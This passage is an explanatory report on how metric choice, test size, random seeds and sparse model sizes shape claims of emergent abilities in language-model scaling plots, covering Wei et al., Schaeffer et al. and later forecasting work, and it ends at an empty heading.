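# Reanalysing published benchmark results: how statistical choices change conclusions about model scaling

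## How a scaling result is produced and what counts as a jump

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A scaling plot shows benchmark scores against the size of the models, the computation used to train them or their release date. Much of the evidence on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps comes from these plots. A reanalysis applies a different statistical analysis to results, outputs or models that others have already published.

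The best-known case is "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than guessing and large ones did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden improvement came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. This matters for safety because a developer who can extrapolate from small models gets warning of a dangerous capability before training the model that has it. If capabilities instead appear without warning, a clean safety test on one model gives little reassurance about the next, larger one.

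### The axes

The cleanest scaling plots use a model family, a group of models of the same design that a developer has trained at several sizes. For example, the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI published in 2020, has eight language models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model contributes one point to the plot. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of size.

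Wei and colleagues put training compute on that axis, in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). A common approximation of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation. The largest model in the open Pythia family has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

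Plotting results against compute or against parameters gives curves of similar shape as long as developers raise both together, which they do not always do. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the older Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train, so the two points nearly coincide on the compute axis and lie a factor of four apart on the parameter axis. Some researchers instead use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as the horizontal axis. When the axis is release date, the points usually come from many model families, so the trend also reflects differences in data and training methods.

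Loss is also the quantity whose scaling researchers understand best. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in the notation above reads:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data grow. There is no agreed formula like this for scores on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

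### One point, from answer to verdict

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on three-digit addition, a result that later writers on emergence took up. OpenAI's researchers drew pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 999 and, after showing the model several solved examples, asked it to add each pair in a question such as "What is 556 plus 497?" The score depends on how many solved examples the researchers choose to include. On four-digit addition, the same model scored 4.0% with no example, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several.

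The team then gave each output 1 if it matched the correct answer exactly and 0 otherwise. "1053" earned 1 and "1043" earned 0, although the only mistake in "1043" was a forgotten carry, which the team often found among the wrong answers. They averaged these scores over the test's 2,000 problems, so 80.2% means 1,604 correct answers. The test's resolution (the smallest difference it can register) is one problem in 2,000, or 0.05 percentage points.

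Many researchers would now normalise the score, for example by subtracting the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. This hardly matters for addition, because always answering 999, the most common sum of two such numbers, would be right only once in a thousand problems. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 30% is only 5 points above chance. Researchers may also smooth the results by averaging several training runs or many tasks into one number. The score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, is already an average over 57 subjects. Researchers may then fit a curve through the points and extend it to larger models. OpenAI judged the addition results without any of these steps. The 13-billion model, the next size down, scored less than 10%, and the paper describes the difference as a "significant jump".

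Other readers placed the jump elsewhere. Wei and colleagues, citing the GPT-3 paper, list 13 billion parameters as the size at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge, and 175 billion for four and five digits. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the curve for multi-digit addition as flat and roughly random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. These accounts can differ even if everyone read the numbers correctly, because whether an ability counts as "present" depends on the threshold the analyst chooses. A score of 5%, for example, would be fifty times the chance level but still negligible compared with 80%.

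### The basic metrics

A metric is the rule that turns a model's output into a score. Five of them carry most of the dispute.

| Metric | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | Average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token; lower is better | p = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69; p = 0.9 gives 0.11 |
| Per-token probability | The probability p itself, which equals e^(−loss) for a single token | A loss of 0.11 corresponds to p = 0.90 |
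| Exact match | 1 if the whole answer equals the target, otherwise 0 | For the target 1053, "1043" scores 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of questions on which the correct option has the highest probability | 0.40 on the correct option and 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 on the others counts as right |
| Brier score | Sum over the options of (truth − probability)², with truth 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest; lower is better | The same four probabilities give 0.36 + 0.1225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.515 |

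For two-option questions, some authors include only one of the two squared terms in the Brier score. This halves the score, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Multiple-choice scores involve a further calculation that is not visible in the final number. As Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explain, the analyst starts with the probability of each option among everything the model might have written, discards everything that is not an option, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.020 to the correct option and 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004 to the wrong ones. After rescaling, these become 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Accuracy and the Brier score therefore depend on the probabilities of all the options, while the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's original probability.

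Two metrics can produce differently shaped scaling curves for the same model family. For example, exact match on arithmetic jumped with model size, but *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly.

### What "emergent" means

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that the score stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find that this is the most used definition in the academic literature. They prefer a stricter test, under which an ability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can find a compact mechanism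 inside the model that explains it. A benchmark curve alone cannot meet that test, however abrupt it is.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reduce the claim to two properties. Sharpness means that the ability seems to go from absent to present at once, and unpredictability means that it does so at a scale nobody could foresee. A rise can have one property without the other. A steep rise may be easy to forecast if earlier model families all rose at the same loss, and a slow one may surprise everybody if nobody measured the small models carefully. Rescoring old answers can show that a rise was less sharp than it looked. Refuting unpredictability requires forecasting the large model's score from the small models alone, so drawing a smooth curve after the large model's score is known is not enough.

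Wei and colleagues describe one past case in which researchers appear not to have foreseen that a larger model would succeed. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters when its prompt included one solved example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which kept the same broad design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also note that the size at which an ability appears can differ between models. On 14 tasks, PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 did not at 175 billion, and they suggest better training data as one possible reason.

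### Four claims that a jump can stand for

In this report a jump is a rise between neighbouring points that is much larger than the rises before it. The word describes the plot and leaves the cause open. People who point to a jump may be claiming any of the following (the scores are invented, for six models in order of size):

- **A discontinuity.** The underlying curve breaks. Just below some size the score is 5%, just above it 70%, and no size in between would give 40%.
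- **A steep but continuous rise.** The score passes through every value between 5% and 70%, within a narrow range of sizes.
- **A change of slope.** Progress speeds up and stays faster, as in 10, 12, 14, 20, 26, 32.
- **A single model above trend.** One score stands out and the next falls back into line, as in 10, 12, 14, 30, 18, 20.

A forecaster would treat a change of slope differently from a single model above trend, because a change of slope alters the expected score of every later model, while the single model may only reflect unusually good training data. Wei and colleagues use the term "phase transition", which suggests a discontinuity, but their definition requires only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones, so a steep continuous rise also meets it.

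### Why a few sizes cannot show a break

The GPT-3 family has no member between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the addition score is 10% at 13 billion, the upper limit of what the paper reports, and 80.2% at 175 billion, an ordinary S-shaped (logistic) curve through both points reaches 26% at 30 billion, 50% at about 64 billion and 65% at 100 billion. A step that stays at 10% up to 60 billion and then jumps to 80.2% also fits both points. A new model at 30 billion could distinguish this curve from this step, but it could not rule out a steeper S-curve or a smaller step somewhere else. Adding more models would leave the same problem, because either a continuous line or a break can always be drawn between two neighbouring sizes.

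The data points do set a minimum for how steep the rise must be. The score climbed by more than 70 percentage points while model size grew 13.5-fold, so any continuous curve through the data must somewhere rise at a rate of at least 62 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. A rise this steep is a strong finding even without a discontinuity.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. Scaling plots usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on counting and addition from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed gave a nearly straight line across sizes and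 another gave a jump. A jump between two single runs may therefore mean only that the smaller model happened to fall in the cluster that failed and the larger model in the cluster that learned.

Small models are also easy to train badly. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 they could see the law, but it extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate curve only with 256. Good settings became easier to find as the models grew, so light tuning distorts a scaling plot most for the smallest models.

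### What a reanalyst has to work with

How far anyone can check a published jump depends on what the original team released.

| Material | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A printed figure | Reading off approximate points and fitting another curve | Exact scores, and any change of metric |
| A table of scores | Exact refitting, another normalisation, another weighting of tasks | How the errors spread over the questions |
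| Per-item results | Averages over subsets, estimates of noise and of item difficulty | Partial credit, if the file records only right and wrong |
| Raw outputs | Scoring the same answers under another metric; loss or Brier score only if the team saved the probabilities | Answers to new questions |
| The models themselves | New questions, new prompts, probabilities for every token | Sizes that nobody trained, and other training runs |

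Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had a different one of these levels of access for each group of models. They could query GPT-3 models through OpenAI's paid interface, so they collected new answers and enlarged the test. For Google's LaMDA family, they had outputs released through BIG-bench, a public collection of over 200 tasks, and compared two metrics on the same tasks. For the remaining families they had only published scores, and could do little more than count the metrics under which jumps had been reported. Even the GPT-3 interface offered only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so extra questions could make each score more precise but could not narrow the gap in which the jump lay.

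Open model families help with this because their developers often publish snapshots from training as well as the finished models. The 2024 study took eight snapshots at each of Pythia's eight sizes, giving 64 points from one family. Finding out what other training runs would have produced requires repeating the training, which is prohibitively expensive for large models. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the training for two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each mix of training data, they reset the final layers to random values 80 times and continued training from there.

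## How the choice of metric changes the shape of the curve

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) explained sudden jumps in scores with a short calculation. Even when loss falls smoothly as models grow, a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers is enough to make the score stay near zero for several model sizes and then climb quickly.

### From loss to exact match

Suppose that a model family's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

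loss(N) = (c/N)^a

The constants c and a are positive (the paper writes the same curve with a negative exponent). Unlike the general loss formula given earlier, this one leaves out the amount of training data and the floor E. Leaving out the floor makes sense for addition, because each problem has one right answer and a perfect model could predict every token of it with certainty. According to the paper, the power law is an illustration, and the argument does not require this form.

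Since the loss on a token is −ln(p), the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now let L stand for the number of tokens in the answer (and no longer for the loss). If every token is right with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the whole answer is right with probability

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

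A more lenient metric counts the wrong tokens. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, which gives

expected wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The paper's appendix has L(1 − ε), with ε defined as the probability of an error. That expression would give the number of correct tokens, so the form above, from the main text, is the right one.

The experiments used token edit distance to count wrong tokens. This is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. If each digit is a token, 1043 is one edit away from the target 1053. Missing and surplus tokens also count, so the distance is slightly larger than L(1 − p).

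For an answer of ten tokens and five models of increasing size, the two metrics look like this:

| Per-token probability p | Loss, −ln(p) | Exact match, p^10 | Expected wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.197 | 1.5 |
| 0.93 | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.7 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.737 | 0.3 |

The loss roughly halves at each step, as it would under a power law if each model were larger than the last by the same multiple. The first step removes two wrong tokens per answer, more than any later step, but raises exact match by less than 3 percentage points. The step from 0.85 to 0.93 in per-token accuracy removes only 0.8 wrong tokens per answer but raises exact match by 29 points. The exact-match scores of the first two models alone, 0.1% and 2.8%, would have given little reason to expect 74% from the fifth.

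### What a longer answer does to the curve

Under this formula, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper or otherwise changing its shape, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). If a = 0.3, which halves the loss for every tenfold increase in size, the curve for a ten-token answer is the single-token curve shifted by a factor of about 2,150. Most scaling plots cover only a few factors of ten. For short answers, such a plot shows the late part of the S-curve, where progress is levelling off, and for long answers it shows the flat beginning and the start of the climb.

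The exponent a determines how steep the curve is. The curve is steepest where the total loss over the answer (L times the loss per token) equals 1 and exact match is about 37%. With a = 0.3, exact match rises there at a rate of about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters.

The formula gives a rough check on how much of an observed jump the metric can account for. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from under 10% to 80.2% as the models grew 13.5-fold. A score of 10% corresponds to a total loss of 2.30 on the answer, and 80.2% to 0.22, so the loss would have had to fall at least tenfold. With a = 0.3, the same growth would have raised the score from 10% to only about 35%.

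The strict metric can explain why the smaller models looked as if they had learned almost nothing, but it does not fully explain how fast the scores rose unless the probability of the correct tokens was also improving fast in that range. The metric alone is therefore an incomplete explanation of this jump. This does not refute the paper, because a tenfold fall can still be smooth and the paper does not commit to an exponent.

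### Rescoring the answers of GPT-3 and LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on answers they collected from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The two tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

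They then scored the same outputs under two metrics. Under exact match, which the paper calls accuracy, scores on targets of four or five digits followed the familiar curve, staying near zero for small models and rising sharply for the largest. Under token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. The outputs were identical, so the difference in shape came from the scoring.

The effect of answer length also roughly matched the formula's prediction. Exact match fell about geometrically as the target got longer, and edit distance grew nearly in proportion to the length. This supports the formula better than the smooth curve alone, because many explanations would allow a lenient metric to look smoother than a strict one, but few would predict how each score changes with target length. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match.

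The evidence for smoothness is weaker than it appears in the plots. Neither metric would reveal a break in the wide gap between the largest model and the next largest, and the paper did not fit a curve to the three smaller models and use it to predict the largest model's edit distance.

A second test used Google's LaMDA family. The authors looked for BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and when they rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

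The choice of metric can make a gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a question has two options, and five models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.60. Accuracy on this question is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, while the squared error falls gradually, with values of 0.36, 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.16. Accuracy jumps between the third model and the fourth because the probability of the correct option passes one half, even though that probability rises by only 0.03.

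In the LaMDA test, the team took tasks on which accuracy jumped and checked whether the Brier score also jumped. They did not look for tasks on which the Brier score jumps but accuracy does not, so the test does not show how often that happens.

### Producing jumps on purpose in vision networks

If the metric can create a jump, choosing a suitable metric should produce one even in a field with no reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues built three examples in image recognition, where they knew of no earlier reports.

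"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with small autoencoders trained on CIFAR100, a standard collection of photographs. An autoencoder squeezes an image through a narrow layer of the network and then tries to reconstruct it. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as that layer got wider. The paper then defines a new metric, the share of test images whose squared error was below a fixed cutoff. With particular cutoffs, the ability to "reconstruct" images appeared suddenly.

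The other two examples use a metric that works like exact match, giving a network a point only if it classifies every image in a group correctly. One example uses transformers (the architecture behind most language models) trained to classify handwritten characters, and the other uses a family of older convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose with network size in an ordinary way, but under the group metric the curve resembled that of a published emergent ability. For the digit networks, the resemblance was closest when the plot showed only a few of the sizes.

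These experiments prove that a metric alone can create a jump, but they cannot show that this is what happened in language models. The digit experiment also groups images at random, which makes them independent draws, so the chance of getting all K right is p^K. The tokens of an arithmetic answer are not independent, so this formula may not apply to them.

### Errors that come together

The paper states in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defends the formula because the curves it produces look like the published ones. How much the false assumption matters depends on where it is used.

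For a single question, multiplying the token probabilities does not require the tokens to be independent, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token's probability already depends on the tokens before it. When the model samples at temperature 1, its chance of writing the whole correct answer is exactly the product of the L token probabilities, each calculated given the correct tokens before it. The calculation is no longer exact when an analyst replaces all these probabilities, across all questions, with a single average p.

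If every token in a ten-token answer has p = 0.7, exact match is 2.8%. If instead half of the questions are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.4, the average p is still 0.7 and the expected number of wrong tokens per answer is still three, but exact match is 50%. Two models can thus have the same token error rate and very different exact-match scores, even though the formula predicts the same score for both.

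Arithmetic errors cluster in a recognisable class of problems. *Tokenization counts* (2024) compared two ways of cutting numbers into tokens. Cutting from the left turns 12345 into 123 and 45, while cutting from the right gives 12 and 345. The two did about equally well on addition when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When a final carry made the sum longer than both, accuracy with tokens cut from the left dropped to 8.25%. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries. The number of digits in an answer is also a poor guide to the number of tokens in it.

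More recent models depart from the formula too. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts. They report that an accuracy of (1 − r)^L, with a constant error rate r per token, does not fit the data well, and that the errors at different positions are correlated. In their alternative, small inaccuracies in the way a model attends to earlier tokens add up over the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

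accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where c is now the length of the task.

If both formulas give 90% accuracy at length 10, the one that assumes independent errors gives 81% at length 20 and 66% at length 40, while the alternative gives 44% and 13%. For very long tasks, the alternative gives the higher accuracy, because it makes accuracy shrink only as a power of the length, while independent errors make it shrink exponentially. The alternative fitted most of the tasks closely, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

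*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also rejects a uniform error rate, for a different reason. If each token had a 1% chance of error, a 100-token text would be free of errors only 37% of the time, and longer texts almost never, yet current models produce coherent text several pages long. The paper argues that most of the risk of error lies in a small share of key tokens. Since the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, accuracy should decay more gently than p^L.

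The central point about metrics still holds, because a smooth improvement in the noise rate is still converted into a score by a nonlinear rule. Raju and Netrapalli varied the length of the task for a given model, while a scaling plot varies the model for a given task. If r in their formula starts at 0.02 and halves from one model to the next, accuracy at length 20 goes from 12% to 22%, 39%, 63% and 86%. But because of the correlations, we can't calculate the curve from p and L alone, so we can't say how large a jump the metric should produce.

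The check on GPT-3's addition score above assumes that the model's answers were sampled. At temperature 0, a model instead writes its most probable token each time, so a token is right whenever the correct option has the highest probability, however narrow its lead. If GPT-3 was run this way, a smaller fall in loss could have produced the same rise in its score.

### Why a step on one question need not be a step on the test

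Schaeffer and colleagues describe a different mechanism for multiple-choice accuracy. The score on a question is 0 until the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and 1 after that. They compare this to a step function, and their schematic plot shows accuracy jumping in the same way.

A benchmark score, however, is an average over many questions. Call the lead of the correct option over its strongest rival the margin (measured, say, in log probability). A question counts as right when its margin is above zero, so accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form, the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

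accuracy = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the following table the mean margin rises by the same 0.4 from each invented model to the next, and only the spread of the questions differs.

| Mean margin μ | All questions alike (σ = 0) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 31% |
| −0.6 | 0% | 1% | 27% | 38% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 21% | 42% | 46% |
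| 0.2 | 100% | 79% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 99% | 73% | 62% |

Only when the questions are nearly alike does the average jump. With a spread of 1 or 2, the same threshold on every single question gives an almost straight line. (Scores well below chance would require wrong options that attract the model systematically, which can happen in tests built around common misconceptions.)

The same formula implies that μ/σ rises from −0.67 to 0.52 when accuracy on a four-option test rises from the chance level of 25% to 70%. If this happens between two neighbouring models and the spread stays the same, the average margin has to rise by 1.2 standard deviations. Such a large change in the probabilities should also show up in a continuous metric. Accuracy can jump without a matching change in the probabilities only if many questions have nearly equal margins, all close to zero at the same model size.

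This may be true of some tasks. Small models often give the options of every question almost the same probability, which would keep the margins close together. The margins could also be close in a task made from a single template, where the questions differ only in a name or a number. But this has to be checked for each task, and comparing accuracy with the Brier score does not check it. Anyone with LaMDA's outputs could plot each question's margin and see whether the margins crossed zero together.

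Because questions differ in difficulty, the curve for a single question can also give a misleading picture of the whole benchmark when a model gets k attempts at each question and needs to succeed only once. If its chance of success on one attempt is s, it fails every time with probability (1 − s)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that the benchmark average follows a much slower power law, because many questions are extremely hard. For example, if s is 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.01 on the other half, ten attempts solve 55% of the test on average. If s were 0.255 on every question, which is the same average, they would solve 95%.

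### How far the authors' claim goes

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They say in both versions that the paper does not claim that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities". In the published one, they add that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

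The press coverage was less careful. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The article also told readers that they need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. The experiments don't support so broad a reassurance, because they cover only two arithmetic tasks, a selection of BIG-bench tasks for one model family and some small vision networks. Later work has also found sharp transitions under continuous metrics, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly concludes that metric choice explains some of the reported cases but not all.

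### Wei's reply and the problem of partial credit

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks that jump under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, but argues that the jump still matters because exact match is often what people want. If the question is 15 + 23, for example, people want the answer 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit is unhelpful for testing whether a model can add, and that any way of doing so would be arbitrary.

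Token edit distance illustrates the arbitrariness. For the target 1053, with one token per digit, the answers 1054 and 9053 are both one edit away, although the first is wrong by 1 and the second by 8,000. The metric measures how much of the text is right, which is sensible to track during training but has little to do with how useful a wrong sum is. In the worked example above, the model with p = 0.85 gets 85% of its tokens right, but a user who needs the complete answer gets it one time in five.

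Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they know of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. If they do, a jump under a strict metric would correspond to a jump in usefulness, even if the loss changes smoothly. The same applies to harm. A program that attacks another system either works or fails, so a developer worried about such programs needs to know when models will start to write complete programs that work. The smooth metric is useful to that developer only for forecasting the strict one.

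The two sides disagree less about forecasting than their titles suggest. Wei said that a smooth substitute metric would be "very significant" if it let researchers predict the abrupt one, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His paper had shown cross-entropy loss improving in small models while their task scores stayed near chance, but this had not enabled him and his colleagues to predict the scores of larger models. He called it an open question whether one could extrapolate the loss of small models to a large one and then convert that loss into an exact-match score.

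Suppose a researcher makes such a forecast in the worked example using only the two smallest models, which have losses of 0.693 and 0.357 and exact-match scores of 0.1% and 2.8%. If the loss keeps falling by the same factor, the formula predicts exact match of 16%, 39% and 62% for the next three models. The true values in the table are 20%, 48% and 74%. The researcher would have predicted the rise but underestimated it by up to 12 points, because the loss fell slightly faster than expected and the tenth power magnified the difference. With real models, the conversion from loss to score would introduce further errors.

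Wei also answers two objections about how the plots are drawn. The first is that the jumps come from the logarithmic size axis. He replies that he redrew one of his plots with a linear axis and still saw a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers space their models by multiples (the three PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). The second objection is that the curves would look continuous with enough model sizes in between. He replies that this may well be true, but that the scores would still be flat up to some size and rise after it, and nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat part. He contrasts this with GPT-4, whose loss on some evaluations OpenAI could predict from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviours are hard to predict even from models trained with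 half the compute.

This second reply works against a forecaster who looks only at exact match, but less well against one who also has the loss, because the loss still changes where the score is flat. Wei responds with empirical evidence that the loss itself has a kink on some tasks, and that on others performance first gets worse with size and then rises sharply. He doubts that any change of metric would make that reversal predictable.

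Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. In that sense, she considers the abilities still unpredictable. The formula p^L does give a rough estimate of when a score should start to rise, if the loss on the correct answers is known. The paper has no equivalent for multiple-choice accuracy, because the loss on the correct option leaves out the probabilities of the wrong ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this as a known obstacle, since scoring only the most probable option weakens the link between loss and score, and looks for other quantities from which to forecast accuracy.

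*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) partly answers Wei's open question. It fitted curves directly to accuracy, using training runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the fit used only runs whose accuracy was at least 5 points above chance, because scores closer to chance varied too much. This rule excludes the models that cause Wei's difficulty, whose scores have not yet begun to rise.

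## How many test items are needed to see small models succeed

Scores near chance are hard to extrapolate partly because most tests are too small to measure them. On a test of N items, the lowest score above zero is 1/N. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 items, so on a plot it looks the same as a model that cannot do the task at all.

### What a score of zero rules out

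If a model gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, it fails all N items with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with a score of zero at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is −ln(0.05) rounded to the nearest whole number. The last column of the table uses the same formula for a model whose true success rate is 0.1%.

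| Items N | Lowest score above zero | Highest true rate compatible with zero successes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 14% | 98% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

Exact match makes the problem worse because scores shrink quickly as answers get longer. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each token right, a researcher needs about 96 problems with five-token answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, 3,100 with ten-token answers and 3.1 million with twenty-token answers. Counting wrong tokens requires far fewer problems. As Schaeffer and colleagues note in an appendix, N answers of L tokens provide N × L tokens to score, so 100 ten-token answers give a resolution of 0.1% for the token error rate.

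On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses hide the small gains instead. It takes about 300 items to show that a model succeeds 1% of the time rather than never, but about 7,200 to show that it scores 26% rather than the 25% expected from guessing, because the usual 95% margin of error shrinks to one percentage point only at that size.

### Larger arithmetic tests for GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) named small test sets as a second cause of apparent jumps, after the choice of metric. If they were right, small models should have low but non-zero accuracy even under exact match. To test this, they generated more problems for their two arithmetic tasks. Every GPT-3 model they tried, including the smallest, then scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy rose with model size.

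For these two tasks, the result contradicts the literal claim that the ability is "not present" in smaller models. The result matters less to someone who wants to use the model, since a model that gets one arithmetic problem in a thousand right is as useless for arithmetic as one that gets none right. The paper does not state how many problems the team added, so readers cannot work out how precise the lowest scores are. The team also did not use those scores to forecast the accuracy of the largest model, which would have been the stronger test.

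### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, did attempt such forecasts. Instead of adding questions, they gave the model more attempts at each one. Their method, PassUntil, samples an answer, checks it, and repeats until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

PU = r/K

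The evaluation used r = 1 or 2 and allowed at most 10,000 attempts per question on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks. A question the model fails 100,000 times gets a pass rate of zero, although by the 3/N rule the true rate could be as high as 0.003%.

The maximum likelihood estimate (the rate that makes the observed result most probable) is r/K, but for small r it is too high on average. With a true rate of 0.001 and r = 1, the average of 1/K is about 0.007, because a few early successes pull it up. Waiting for a second success and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove this bias.

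At such low rates, a few unsuitable questions can also account for most of the score. One task asks models to name a film described in emojis, and a model can easily name the film "It" by accident. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions from this task. They also removed 3 of 50 from a test of reasoning about dates, including one that already contained the answer.

They then fitted the pass rates with the formula

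PU ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is now the number of parameters. This is the exact-match curve from the previous section, with the answer length absorbed into c. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln PU) = ln c − α ln N

A score of zero cannot be plotted on this line because its logarithm is minus infinity, so the method requires even the smallest models to have a non-zero pass rate. It also requires tasks that cannot be passed by guessing, so it does not work for multiple-choice questions.

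### How accurate the forecasts were

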